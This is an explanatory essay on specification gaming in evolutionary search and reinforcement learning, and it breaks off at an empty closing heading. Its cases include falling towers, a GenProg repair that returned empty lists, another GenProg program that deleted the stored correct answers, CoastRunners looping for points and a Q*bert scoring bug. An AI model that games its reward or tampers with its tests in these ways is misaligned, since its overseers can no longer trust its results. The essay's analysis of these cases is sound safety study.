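# Evolved exploits without intent: specification gaming, designer error or legitimate creativity

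## How evolutionary search works and why its results surprise

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps those that score best. Engineers use these programs to look for designs that are hard to work out by hand, such as lens systems, robot controllers and software repairs. Biologists use them to study evolution on a computer, where a hundred generations can take an afternoon. The method is based on Darwin's idea that reproduction, variation and selection can produce well-adapted forms without planning.

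Evolutionary search often produces good results, but sometimes a solution scores highly in a way the designer would reject. Such a solution is an exploit, whoever or whatever is to blame. Researchers have traded stories about exploits for decades, and people who worry about AI safety now cite them too, because many AI systems also learn by maximising a score.

### The loop

Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 are among the best-known products of evolutionary search. Sims, then at the computer maker Thinking Machines, evolved bodies made of jointed blocks and driven by simulated muscles in a simulated physical world. He explains in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), a short video with commentary, that the process begins with several hundred creatures. Each is at first only a random set of coded growth instructions, its genes, which specify the blocks, the joints and the wiring of a simple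 nervous system.

The program builds a body from each set of instructions, lets it move in the simulated world for about ten seconds of simulated time, and scores it using a rule called the fitness function. Apart from a few checks that remove malformed bodies, the program compares creatures only by this score.

After scoring the creatures, Sims's program selected the survivors, which in a typical run were the top fifth, 60 out of 300. Their offspring filled the other 240 places, and higher-scoring survivors had more offspring. To make each one, the program copied a parent's genes and altered them at random (a block slightly longer, a joint in a new place) or spliced together the genes of two parents. It then tested the new population the same way and repeated the process for 50 to 100 generations. Over a hundred generations, the program tested about 24,000 new bodies, nearly all descended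 from creatures that had already scored well.

In symbols, one turn of the loop is

P(t+1) = G( P(t), f(P(t)), r(t) )

where P(t) is the current population, f is the whole test that turns a creature into a score, r(t) is a batch of random numbers, and G is the fixed rule for keeping and copying.

Some digital evolution has no fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, compares selection by a fitness function to breeding horses for speed. It contrasts this with open-ended evolution, in which nobody sets a target and digital organisms compete for memory or processor time. An early example it gives is Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray built in 1990. Ray let self-copying programs loose on a virtual machine, made the copying slightly unreliable, and had the system remove the oldest programs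 and those that made the most errors. Among the descendants were parasites, short programs that had no copying code of their own and ran a neighbour's instead. *Computational Life* (2024) describes later experiments that start from random code instead of a designed ancestor, in which a self-copying program arises and quickly takes over the available space.

A Tierra parasite is not an exploit in the sense defined above, because an exploit needs both a score and an intention behind the score. Ray hoped for an interesting tree of life, but he did not score programs on whether they produced one. Some experiments add a task to this kind of open-ended evolution. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) start with random 32-byte programs and let self-copying arise without help. A program that correctly evaluates a polynomial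 gets more chances to interact with other programs, which is how programs reproduce. A program could in principle pass this check in a way the experimenters would not accept.

### Sims's falling creatures

When Sims first tried to evolve movement on land, he simulated a world with gravity and friction and measured each creature's fitness as its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, the hope was for creatures that moved with clever limbs or snakelike motions. Instead, evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which kept up their speed for longer.

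Taller bodies scored higher because they fell further. When an idealised thin pole of height h topples without its foot slipping, its centre of mass starts above the foot and ends h/2 to one side, so its average ground velocity over ten seconds is h/20. Doubling the height doubles the score. If the pole then tips over once more, end over end, its centre of mass travels a further h. None of this takes muscles, sensors or timing. Small steps towards the design also raise the score immediately, since a body slightly taller than its parent falls slightly further. A leg is likely to add much less to the score until joint, muscle and rhythm fit together.

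Before each test, Sims's program switched off friction and muscles and let the body collapse until its centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. Only then did the program start to measure movement, so towers could no longer use the energy stored in their height. The runs then produced creatures that shuffled, hopped, crawled like inchworms or rocked themselves forward by waving a limb in the air. In related experiments, where two creatures competed for control of a cube, Sims took the same precaution and also started each creature behind a slanting plane, so that taller bodies began further from the cube.

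The episode involves three things that are easily confused: the specification, the designer's intent and the evolved behaviour. The specification is everything that determines what earns a reward in practice. Here it included the velocity formula, the ten-second limit, the simulated physics and the standing start. The definition has to be that wide because Sims fixed the problem by changing the start, without having to change the velocity formula. The designer's intent is the result Sims wanted, whether or not anyone had written it down, which was creatures that propel themselves over the ground. That intent was fairly loose, since Sims used the word "walking" for any way of getting about on land, and the limb-wavers counted. The evolved behaviour was falling, which was excellent by the specification but useless for what Sims wanted.

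A case like this could be judged as specification gaming, designer error or legitimate creativity. In *Specification gaming*, an essay from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Designer error is a mismatch between specification and intent that the designer could reasonably have avoided. Legitimate creativity is a solution that is both original and effective (the standard definition of creativity, which Lehman and colleagues adopt) and that the designer merely failed to expect.

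### A process without intent

Any verdict on these exploits has to fit a process in which the designer's wish plays no part. The search loop uses only the current population, its scores and some random numbers. If a second researcher had wanted toppling towers and had run Sims's original program with the same velocity score and the same random numbers, the two runs would have produced identical creatures.

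Like the search loop, the creatures had no access to what the designer wanted. Their sensors registered joint angles, contact with surfaces and, in some experiments, the direction of a light, but not the score or the reason for it. A tall body fell because of its shape, and its genes spread because falling bodies scored highly. The process is intent-free in the sense that nothing in it represents the designer's goal or chooses to evade it.

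The comparison with horse breeding can mislead here, because a breeder judges the horses themselves in every round of selection. A breeder who wanted runners would not breed from a horse that covered the first few metres by collapsing out of the gate, however fast its time. A fitness function contains only the criteria someone wrote into it before the first generation. Sims did inspect the winners after a run ended, and sometimes started new runs from existing creatures. Human intent therefore does shape an evolutionary project as a whole, but it acts from outside the loop, when a person edits the specification or picks a favourite.

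### Why authors are surprised by their own algorithms

A person can write every line of a program and still not foresee what it will produce. Lehman and colleagues explain this with a result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936: for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. This result is stronger than the explanation needs. It rules out a general method for predicting the outcome of every program, including programs that may never stop, but an evolutionary run of a hundred generations always stops, and anyone can learn how it ends by running it.

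A plainer explanation for the surprise is the amount of calculation involved. Someone can know a set of rules without having worked out everything that follows from them, and working out what followed from Sims's rules took thousands of simulated lives, or about three hours on a 32-processor machine of the time. Chance adds to the difficulty, since separate runs with the same fitness function could produce completely different ways of moving. But chance is not the underlying cause, because even when the random numbers are fixed in advance and the run is fully determined, its designer still does not know how it will end.

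Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, trace the difficulty to the difference between two languages. The designer builds the system in L1, which describes parts and their local interactions, such as the blocks, joints and muscle forces in Sims's work. An observer describes the running system in L2, with words such as walking, hopping and falling. The observer is surprised when the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious, which can happen even if the observer knows the design completely.

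They add that designers of evolved robots usually state the fitness function in L2 terms. But Sims's creatures suggest that the designer thinks in L2 and then writes down a measurement that captures less. "Walking" belongs to L2, while average ground velocity is only a measurement, and a walking body and a falling one can both score well on it.

For Ronald and Sipper, it also matters how long the surprise lasts. They imagine an engineer who evolves a robot to clear rubbish from office floors. It picks up 72% of the items and the client is delighted, but the engineer cannot explain in terms of sensors and motors why it works. Ronald and Sipper write that evolved robots surprise their designers "even when they are working as designed". In a companion paper, *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, they call this "unsurprising surprise", meaning that the engineer expects to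 find the result puzzling, within limits, and carries on. Sims's towers are the reverse case, because nobody wanted them but they are easy to understand from the video. The strength or duration of people's surprise is therefore a poor test of whether a result is an exploit.

Surprise is in any case a fact about the observer. Lehman and colleagues define it as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and place it in the experimenter's subjective experience. There is a mathematical version of the same thought. *Novelty or Surprise?* (2013) sets out a proposal by Itti and Baldi, who measure surprise by how far an observation D shifts an observer's beliefs about the possible models M of the world:

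surprise = Σ P(M|D) · log₂ [ P(M|D) / P(M) ]

P(M) is the observer's belief in a model before the observation, P(M|D) is the belief afterwards, and the sum runs over all the models.

Suppose an experimenter gives a run one chance in 32 of producing fallers rather than walkers, while a colleague who has seen such runs before gives it one in two. The run produces fallers, and both are now certain of the result. The experimenter's surprise is log₂ 32, or 5 units, and the colleague's is log₂ 2, or 1 unit. If they watch the same recording again, their surprise is zero because they have no beliefs left to revise. Whether the creature is an exploit does not depend on how surprised they are.

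People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened, and Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this hindsight bias before judging an experimenter's foresight. Sims may not have foreseen, before the first run, that a tower could score well on ground velocity by toppling over, even though this seems obvious once someone has described it.

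## Tracing an exploit to its source in the experiment

Watching one of Sims's towers fall was enough to diagnose the exploit. Many other exploits first appear as a suspiciously good number in a results file, and the experimenter has to work back from that number to its cause. It helps to write down the score exactly as the program computes it, the result the designer wanted, the behaviour the run produced, and the step at which a good score stopped meaning a good result.

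The last entry takes some investigation, because several steps lie between a behaviour and its score. The program places a candidate in test conditions, simulates what happens, measures some aspect of it, and runs code that turns the measurement into a number. To find the faulty step, an experimenter can keep the evolved solution fixed and change one step at a time. Trying new starting conditions or inputs checks the test, and using a more accurate physics program checks the simulator. Scoring a recording of the same behaviour with a different formula checks the measure, and working out the score by hand checks the code.

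Some disappointing results don't need this treatment. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved neural networks to play Atari video games. In the submarine game Seaquest, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. This was poor play and it scored poorly, so the scoring reflected what the researchers wanted, and the search had got stuck on a bad strategy.

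### The measure: Krcah's jumping creatures

Peter Krcah of Charles University in Prague wanted block creatures like Sims's that would jump as high as possible. Lehman and colleagues, who include Krcah, describe two attempts to measure jumping. Krcah's first fitness function was the greatest height the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. It produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally produced a tall tower that stood still.

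The tower can beat a jumper without moving. If a 15 cm jumper's centre of gravity starts halfway up, at 7.5 cm, a 7 cm leap raises it to 14.5 cm. An evenly built tower 30 cm tall already has its centre of gravity at 15 cm.

Krcah then changed the measure. The program now noted which block was closest to the ground at the start and scored the greatest distance from the ground that this block reached. In symbols, with z_i(t) for the height of block i at time t,

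score = max over t of z_k(t), where k is the lowest block at t = 0

A motionless tower scores roughly zero on this formula. Yet some extremely tall individuals in the output had "jumps" nearly ten times better than before. When Krcah watched them, none was jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, toppled head first and somersaulted, which swung the foot high into the air.

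A 70 cm pole that ended upside down would have its foot 70 cm up and score 70, against 7 for the real jumper. To match that by jumping, a creature would need ten times the real jumper's energy per kilogram and, under normal gravity, a takeoff speed of about 3.7 metres per second instead of 1.2. The pole needs little muscle power because it is top-heavy. As it turns over, its heavy head falls 70 cm and its light foot rises 70 cm, while its midpoint ends up about as high as it began. The falling head releases more energy than the rising foot takes up. As with Sims's towers, a slightly longer body also scores slightly more.

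The physics and the starting position could stay as they were, since the trouble lay in the formula. Krcah wanted a gap under the whole creature, but the formula followed one block, which stopped being the lowest as soon as the body turned over. A closer match is

score = max over t of [ min over i of z_i(t) ]

which takes whichever block is lowest at each moment. A pole standing on its head scores zero. Even this version has a weakness, because a tall, top-heavy creature could snatch its foot up towards its head and be well clear of the ground for an instant before it fell.

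### The test: empty lists and alternating food

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software. A user supplies the faulty program and a set of tests, and GenProg breeds altered versions, favouring those that pass more tests. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a conference talk by Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, listed what happened when the tests were weak. In an early trial, GenProg was given a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. Five tests checked normal behaviour, such as fetching a page. GenProg closed the hole by removing POST altogether. After the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

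The best-known case comes from a trial at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where researchers gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked that the output was in order. For an output list y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, that condition is

yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1

GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list. An empty list has no neighbouring pairs, so none can be in the wrong order and the condition holds. Logicians call a claim about every member of an empty collection vacuously true, because there is no member to contradict it.

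The test lacked a second condition:

for every value v, the output contains v exactly as many times as the input does

Given the input 3, 1, 2, the empty list now fails because all three numbers are missing, and only 1, 2, 3 passes. If the added condition had required only that the output be as long as the input, 1, 1, 1 would also have passed. A test suite still tries only a limited number of inputs, so a program that had merely stored the right answers for those inputs would pass too.

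In other GenProg experiments, the fitness function compared a program's output with the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, although they were still plainly broken. Lehman and colleagues explain that one of the programs had deleted the files when it ran. With the files gone, the test gave full marks to that program and its peers. A jump in a program's score without any change in its code, as happened with the peers, suggests that the test has changed.

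Another project limited the processor time a program could use, to stop programs that would otherwise run forever. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

Weimer recommends asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. An empty program would pass a test that only requires the program to finish within ten seconds, or one that only requires some bad text to be absent from the output.

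A test can also be too regular. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune studied how neural networks can learn new things without losing what they already know. In each simulated lifetime, a network encountered a series of objects several times and was rewarded or punished for eating them. They reshuffled which objects were edible in every generation so that each network would have to learn the answers instead of inheriting them.

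Some of the best networks surprised the researchers by having almost no connections and ignoring most of their sensory input. These networks could avoid poison without being able to tell it from food, because the two always alternated. After some initial feedback, a network could eat one item, refuse the next, and make the correct choice every time. When food and poison are equally common and arrive in random order, the same rule is right only about half the time.

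In this experiment the measure was sound, because the researchers did want networks that ate food and avoided poison. The mistake was in the order of presentation, and randomising it solved the problem.

### The simulator: energy from nowhere

Physics simulators advance time in small steps, and each step introduces some error. When Sims tried to evolve swimmers, the simulator at first used the simplest method, the Euler method, which treats each part's speed and acceleration as constant until the next step. That worked well for ordinary motion, but errors could build up when parts moved fast. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

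A textbook example shows why fast twitching pays. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, real physics keeps the total energy constant, but under the Euler method each step multiplies it:

new energy = old energy × (1 + ω²Δt²)

Here Δt is the length of the step and ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per second. If ωΔt is 0.1, the weight's energy grows by 1% per step and doubles in about 70 steps. If the weight bounces a tenth as fast, its energy grows by only 0.01% per step. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, but the same kind of error gives quick, jerky movement an advantage.

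The attempt to evolve jumping exposed a second bug, in the code that handled collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the program threw it unrealistically high into the air. Sims concluded that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any energy leak, even one due to rounding errors. He called evolution a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not the most practical one. He later released some of the outtakes as "Virtual Creature Bloopers".

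Nick Cheney and colleagues met a related problem with soft robots, whose bodies consist of small flexible cells. To save computing time, their simulator adjusted the time step to the body. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and simulated them in shorter steps. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, so the program simulated them in long steps. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the program detected a collision and applied a force to push them back up. The repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

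The length of the time step strongly affects how much energy a cell gets back. A cell moving down at one metre per second sinks 1 mm in a one-millisecond step and 10 mm in a ten-millisecond step. If the corrective force works like a spring, a cell that sinks ten times as deep gets back a hundred times as much energy. Cheney and colleagues raised the minimum body size, changed the time-step rule and increased the damping on contact with the ground.

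An experimenter can detect an exploit of numerical error by rerunning the same creature with a shorter time step, because the advantage shrinks along with the error. By contrast, Sims's falling towers would score just as well in a perfect simulator, since real tall objects also fall over.

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Rudner and Toner (2021) class simulator bugs among the simplest specification problems, which engineers usually notice well before deploying a system. Krakovna and colleagues take such cases more seriously because they attribute them to a designer's false assumption about how the world works. A system that manages real traffic has no simulator to exploit, but its designers might wrongly assume that the routing software has no security holes. Both views can be right, since it is harder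 to look for an assumption that never occurred to the designer than to notice a simulated robot shooting into the air.

### The implementation of the score: CoastRunners and Q\*bert

The code that awards the points may contain a mistake even when the measure, the test and the simulated physics are all as the designer intended. Victoria Krakovna, the first author of the DeepMind essay on specification gaming, distinguishes reward gaming from reward tampering. In reward gaming, the reward is badly designed but the code implements it correctly. In reward tampering, the code implements the reward wrongly, or the reward depends on something in the environment that the system can interfere with. Her examples are two exploits of computer games.

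The example of gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an experiment with the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The experiment used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a single player by trial and error to earn more reward instead of breeding a population, but the exploit can be traced in the same way. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The OpenAI team assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in a set of racing games for measuring how well reinforcement learning systems learn.

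The trained player found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. The game had counted every point correctly, and the mismatch arose when the team chose to use that score to measure success in a race.

In Krakovna's example of tampering, the mistake was in the game itself, Q\*bert. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes their colour to finish each level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved networks with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers to play it. Each round, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of the current network, played a game with each, and blended the best 50 into the next network.

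One evolved network finished the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the network quickly gained points, reaching nearly a million before the time limit. The previous best score was around 24,000. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. Lehman and colleagues add that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug either.

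The network could not trigger the bug reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their opening moves. The best of three long training runs averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, which is consistent with a few very high scores and many low ones.

Another Q\*bert exploit is harder to classify because the published accounts differ. The player lured an enemy into following it off the edge of the pyramid, collected the points for killing the enemy, and repeated the cycle. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player lost a life each time but earned enough points to gain a new one, which would be gaming, since the rules worked as written. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, attribute the cycle to a known bug that kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life, which would be an implementation fault. A video of the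 play might look the same either way, so settling the question would require the game's code or someone who knows what its developers intended.

In the later DeepMind essay, Krakovna and colleagues use the term "reward tampering" more narrowly, for a system that manipulates the objective as it exists in the world, such as a reward function stored on a computer or the preferences in a person's head. The Q\*bert network does not fit this meaning because it only worked the joystick and never touched the scoring code. The GenProg program that deleted the correct answers comes much closer.

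### Three levels of specification

Rudner and Toner give a general way to describe such mismatches, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification fully describes what the designer wants: the mug reaches its new place in reasonable time and nothing gets broken. The design specification is the stand-in that the designer builds into the system, perhaps a formula that penalizes slowness, putting the mug in the wrong place and coming too close to other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot does when it runs.

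With only three levels, a badly chosen formula is a gap between ideal and design, and a bug is a gap between design and behaviour. Krakovna adds a level between design and behaviour called the implementation, which is the code that actually runs. This separates bugs from cases where the code is right but the system performs badly. In Q\*bert, the bug is a gap between design and implementation, while the 22 low-scoring games are a gap between implementation and behaviour, because the network missed points that the faulty code would have given it.

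| Case | Ideal | Design | Revealed | Where the exploit arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krcah's second measure | Jump high | Height reached by the block that starts lowest | A top-heavy pole flips over | Ideal to design |
| GenProg's sorting program | Sort the list correctly | Output is in order | Always returns an empty list | Ideal to design |
| GenProg's deleted files | Produce the right output | Match the stored answers | Deletes the answers | Design to implementation |
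| Food and poison | Learn which objects are edible | Eat correctly in a fixed alternating series | Eats every second item | Ideal to design |
| Sims's swimmers | Swim | Speed in realistic simulated water | Twitches small parts | Design to implementation |
| Cheney's soft robots | Move across the ground | Movement over solid ground | Vibrates on a few cells | Design to implementation |
| CoastRunners | Finish the race quickly | Points for hitting targets | Circles in a lagoon | Ideal to design |
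| Q\*bert | Play the game well | Points under the game's rules | Hops about while platforms blink | Design to implementation |

Some of these placements are debatable. Cheney and colleagues chose their time-step rule deliberately, so one could call it a poor design rather than a faulty implementation. A successful repair also doesn't always reveal the source, because a change at one step can make up for a weakness at another. Sims got rid of the falling towers by changing the start of the test, but a formula that ignored distance gained by falling might also have worked.

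Finding the step also leaves open who was at fault. Weimer describes an attempt to use GenProg with the test software of PHP, a programming language. When a program ends, the operating system reports how it ended in a single number, different parts of which record different facts. PHP's test software and the GenProg code wrapped around it decoded that number differently, so a program that always crashed was recorded as passing, and GenProg offered one as its repair. Weimer asked the audience to imagine this happening at a company and to consider whose "fault" or "responsibility" it would be. The trace leads to the point where the two pieces of software exchange the number, but the fault could lie with the people who wrote PHP's test software, the people who wrote the wrapper, or whoever combined the two without checking that a crash counted as a failure.

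## Telling an exploit from a legitimate solution

Finding the step where a score went wrong explains a surprising result, but someone still has to decide whether to keep it. Krakovna and colleagues argue that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum with no objective dividing line. Their example from the undesirable end is a robot arm that flipped over a Lego brick instead of stacking it. They place Move 37 at the desirable end. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played this move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and it surprised experts and turned out to be pivotal.

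The flipped brick appears in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, by Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017). They trained a simulated arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Random movements almost never produce a finished stack, so the arm learned nothing when the team rewarded only that. They added smaller rewards for intermediate steps such as lifting the brick. In one version, the program calculated the lifting reward from the wrong point on the brick, which according to Krakovna and colleagues was its bottom face. Turning the brick over puts that face on top, so the arm could collect the reward without stacking anything. With better rewards, the finished system stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

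Krakovna and colleagues order their spectrum by how correct the specification is. In Go, the rules determine who wins, and AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, so a move that helps win the game can hardly be a loophole. Brick stacking has no such rules, and they suggest that a fuller specification would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Nobody can tell how correct a specification is without knowing what the designer wanted, so a solution's place on the spectrum depends on the designer's intent as well as on the behaviour.

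### Categories instead of a spectrum

Lehman and colleagues divide their cases into four categories. The first is misspecified fitness functions, which includes Sims's falling towers. The second is "unintended debugging", where solutions exploit unknown bugs, as in Q\*bert. The third is what they call legitimate solutions, which exceed the experimenter's expectations without subverting the experimenter's intent or exploiting a bug. The last is convergence with biology, which overlaps with the others because a lifelike result may or may not be welcome. It includes evolved programs that filled up with junk code until the runs became very slow, which no programmer wanted.

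This scheme treats a solution as illegitimate if it subverts the designer's intent or exploits a bug, but a bug can be present without helping the solution. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long as before. The change had disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved arm still reached its target by slowly turning its elbow away and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. Lehman and colleagues classify this as unintended debugging. But the bug made the task harder, and the arm scored by reaching the target, as the researchers had asked.

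### Three tests

An experimenter could check three things instead of sorting cases by their cause: whether the designer would accept the solution once they understood it, whether it still works outside the test conditions, and whether it serves the purpose behind the task. The first check is the closest to the definition of an exploit.

A designer has to understand a solution before judging whether it is an exploit, because first impressions can mislead. Babak Hodjat was trying out a distributed computing platform on a standard problem, the multiplexer, which is a switch where some inputs carry data and the others select which piece of data to pass on. Evolution produced a set of rules that seemed far too small to do this. According to Lehman and colleagues, the experimenters suspected an exploit and tested the rules on every possible input, expecting to find a mistake in the fitness calculation.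 The rules got every case right. A small set was enough because the rules relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

A small example shows how order can save rules. Suppose a switch must output x when s is 0 and y when s is 1, and each rule can only output a fixed 0 or 1. If the rules may run in any order, the switch needs four of them, one for each value of x and one for each value of y. If the software goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies, three are enough:

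1. If s = 0 and x = 1, output 1.
2. If s = 1 and y = 1, output 1.
3. Output 0.

Hodjat's rules passed the robustness test for inputs because every possible input had already been tried. They might still fail on software that evaluated them in a different order. That would matter only if someone planned to move the rules to such software, in which case it would be a serious defect.

Lehman and colleagues compare the multiplexer to a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose connections software can rearrange. The circuit had to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. The circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled parts with no connection to the main circuit, which suggested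 that those parts were influencing it electromagnetically.

Lehman and colleagues count this design as a legitimate solution, although it fails the robustness test. A manufacturer could not sell it, because it might not work on the next chip or on a hot day. Someone studying what evolution can do with real hardware might still be delighted with it, since a human designer would probably never have used the effects it relies on.

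All three tests give the same result for the robots of Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici. These physical robots had two wheels and two light sensors, and their task was to drive towards a light. In a well-known design for this task by Valentino Braitenberg, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so the robot steers towards the light with small corrections. Watson and Ficici wanted to know whether evolution would produce the same design. Many of their robots instead spun towards the light in loops, and some backed into it.

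Spinning kept working at high motor speeds, where Braitenberg's design could not correct itself quickly enough. It also coped better with small differences between robots and got stuck in corners less often. It was easier to evolve because far more combinations of settings produce useful spinning than produce the delicate balance of Braitenberg's design. Although spinning looks wasteful, the designers had good reason to accept it, unless they had wanted the robots for a job that spinning would disrupt, such as carrying drinks.

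### Elbow walking and the forced gripper

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage. Before any damage, they evolved a library of gaits in simulation. They described each gait by the share of time that each leg touched the ground, rounded to one of five values from 0 to 1. Six legs with five values each give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and the program kept the fastest gait it found for each one, typically about 13,000 gaits in total. When the real robot was damaged, it tried promising gaits from the library and used each result to revise its predictions for similar ones. It usually found a workable limp in about a minute.

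One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground the whole time. The team thought this was impossible, but the program found a gait for it. In the video, the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The program ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's initial moment on its feet did not count.

Elbow walking resembles the flipped brick, since in both cases something turned over and satisfied a measurement in an unexpected way. Lehman and colleagues still count elbow walking as legitimate. The experimenters wanted as many different gaits as possible, and this one differed from the others. It could also be useful to a robot with broken feet.

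The elbow gait would be less useful to a robot that had lost whole legs. Cully and colleagues describe their measure as contact between the *leg* and the ground, and a robot on its elbows is using its legs all the time. The library would therefore wrongly list the gait as needing no legs. After the real robot lost a leg, the gaits that still worked were mostly those that used that leg least, so this mislabelling could lead it to try gaits that depend on the missing leg.

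The real robot estimated its speed with a camera mounted on top, and when it flipped over, the estimates could be wrong by several metres. The team therefore set any distance below zero or above two metres to zero, so a real robot might have walked well on its elbows and still scored zero.

The forced gripper is harder to judge because the researchers had two conflicting aims. Ecarlat and colleagues used the same kind of algorithm to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the arm pushed the box towards its own base, then swept its hand across the table so fast that the box forced the fingers apart and became wedged between them. The arm could then carry the box to many positions.

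This was an excellent solution if the purpose was to move the box to many places, but it defeated the experiment if the purpose was to find out what an arm can do without gripping. Lehman and colleagues take the second view and write that the solution undermined the experimenters' intent. Whether the trick would work on a real arm probably depends on the fault, since fingers with a dead motor might give way, while jammed ones might break.

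### The step counter

In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) evolved small self-copying programs that had to follow a winding trail of food. A program could sense only the square it was on, which indicated either the next move (go straight, turn left or turn right) or that the program had left the trail. Each new square of trail doubled the program's bonus, and each step off the trail cancelled one doubling. Since no program could sense the end of the trail in advance, the researchers thought the best possible strategy was to take one step past the end and then stop.

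In one of 50 populations, a program did better and never left the food on trails with right turns. Lehman and colleagues report that it counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end of the trail, but in the more detailed account by Grabowski and colleagues, it turned round after a fixed number of steps and went back.

The number came from an instruction that read its own position in the program's code, which happened to be 128. The program left its counting loop when its step counter reached 128, after 127 steps. Both right-turning trails used during evolution had exactly 127 steps after the third turn, which the researchers had not planned. Earlier versions of the program had nearly the same loop, but it only worked on right-turning trails after a mutation inserted an extra instruction and moved the position-reading one to 128.

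Grabowski and colleagues then tested the program on new trails. When they lengthened a familiar right-turning trail, the program turned back before the end. On an unfamiliar right-turning trail, it followed the food all the way but failed to reproduce. On an unfamiliar left-turning trail, it went the wrong way at the first turn. They call the strategy "brittle in unfamiliar environments".

By the robustness test, the step counter resembles the networks that ate every second item because food and poison always alternated. Both relied on a regularity the researchers had accidentally created. Lehman and colleagues classed the networks as a case of misspecified fitness functions, but the step counter as a legitimate solution. The difference is in what the researchers were studying. The networks avoided the learning that their designers wanted to study. Grabowski and colleagues were studying how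 programs evolve to store and use past experience, and counting steps is a way of doing that.

### Where the tests disagree

| Case | Acceptance | Robustness | Purpose | Category in Lehman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's towers | No | Yes, real towers fall too | No | Misspecified fitness function |
| Forced gripper | Depends on the aim | Depends on the fault | Moves the box, but defeats the study of a disabled gripper | Unintended debugging |
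| Elbow walking | Yes | Doubtful on the real robot | Could help with broken feet, but not with missing legs | Legitimate |
| Step counter | Yes, as a research result | No | Shows how a complex behaviour evolves, but is a poor general trail-follower | Legitimate |
| Multiplexer | Yes | Yes for all inputs, perhaps not on other software | Yes | Legitimate |
| Thompson's circuit | Yes, as a research result | No | Informative as research, useless as a product | Legitimate |
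| Spinning robots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legitimate |

Robustness alone cannot distinguish an exploit from a legitimate solution. Sims's falling towers and the flipped brick would both work outside the simulator, but both are exploits. Thompson's circuit fails when moved to another chip, yet researchers still admire it. Failure in new conditions counts against a solution only if someone needs it to work there.

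Acceptance has a different weakness, because designers can change their minds after they see a result. Cully's team had no opinion beforehand about walking on elbows because they thought the case was impossible. A designer might also reject a good solution because it looks silly, or accept a poor one because it makes a good story.

That leaves purpose, which explains most of the disagreements in the table. Designers often have more than one purpose and may not have decided which matters most, so Krakovna and colleagues are right that the behaviour alone does not settle whether a result is an exploit or a legitimate solution. But the verdict need not be arbitrary. Once someone has said that a circuit must work on any chip of the same type, anyone can check whether it does. An experimenter can justify almost any result by choosing a purpose afterwards, so it helps to write the purpose down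 before the run.

### Effective at what?

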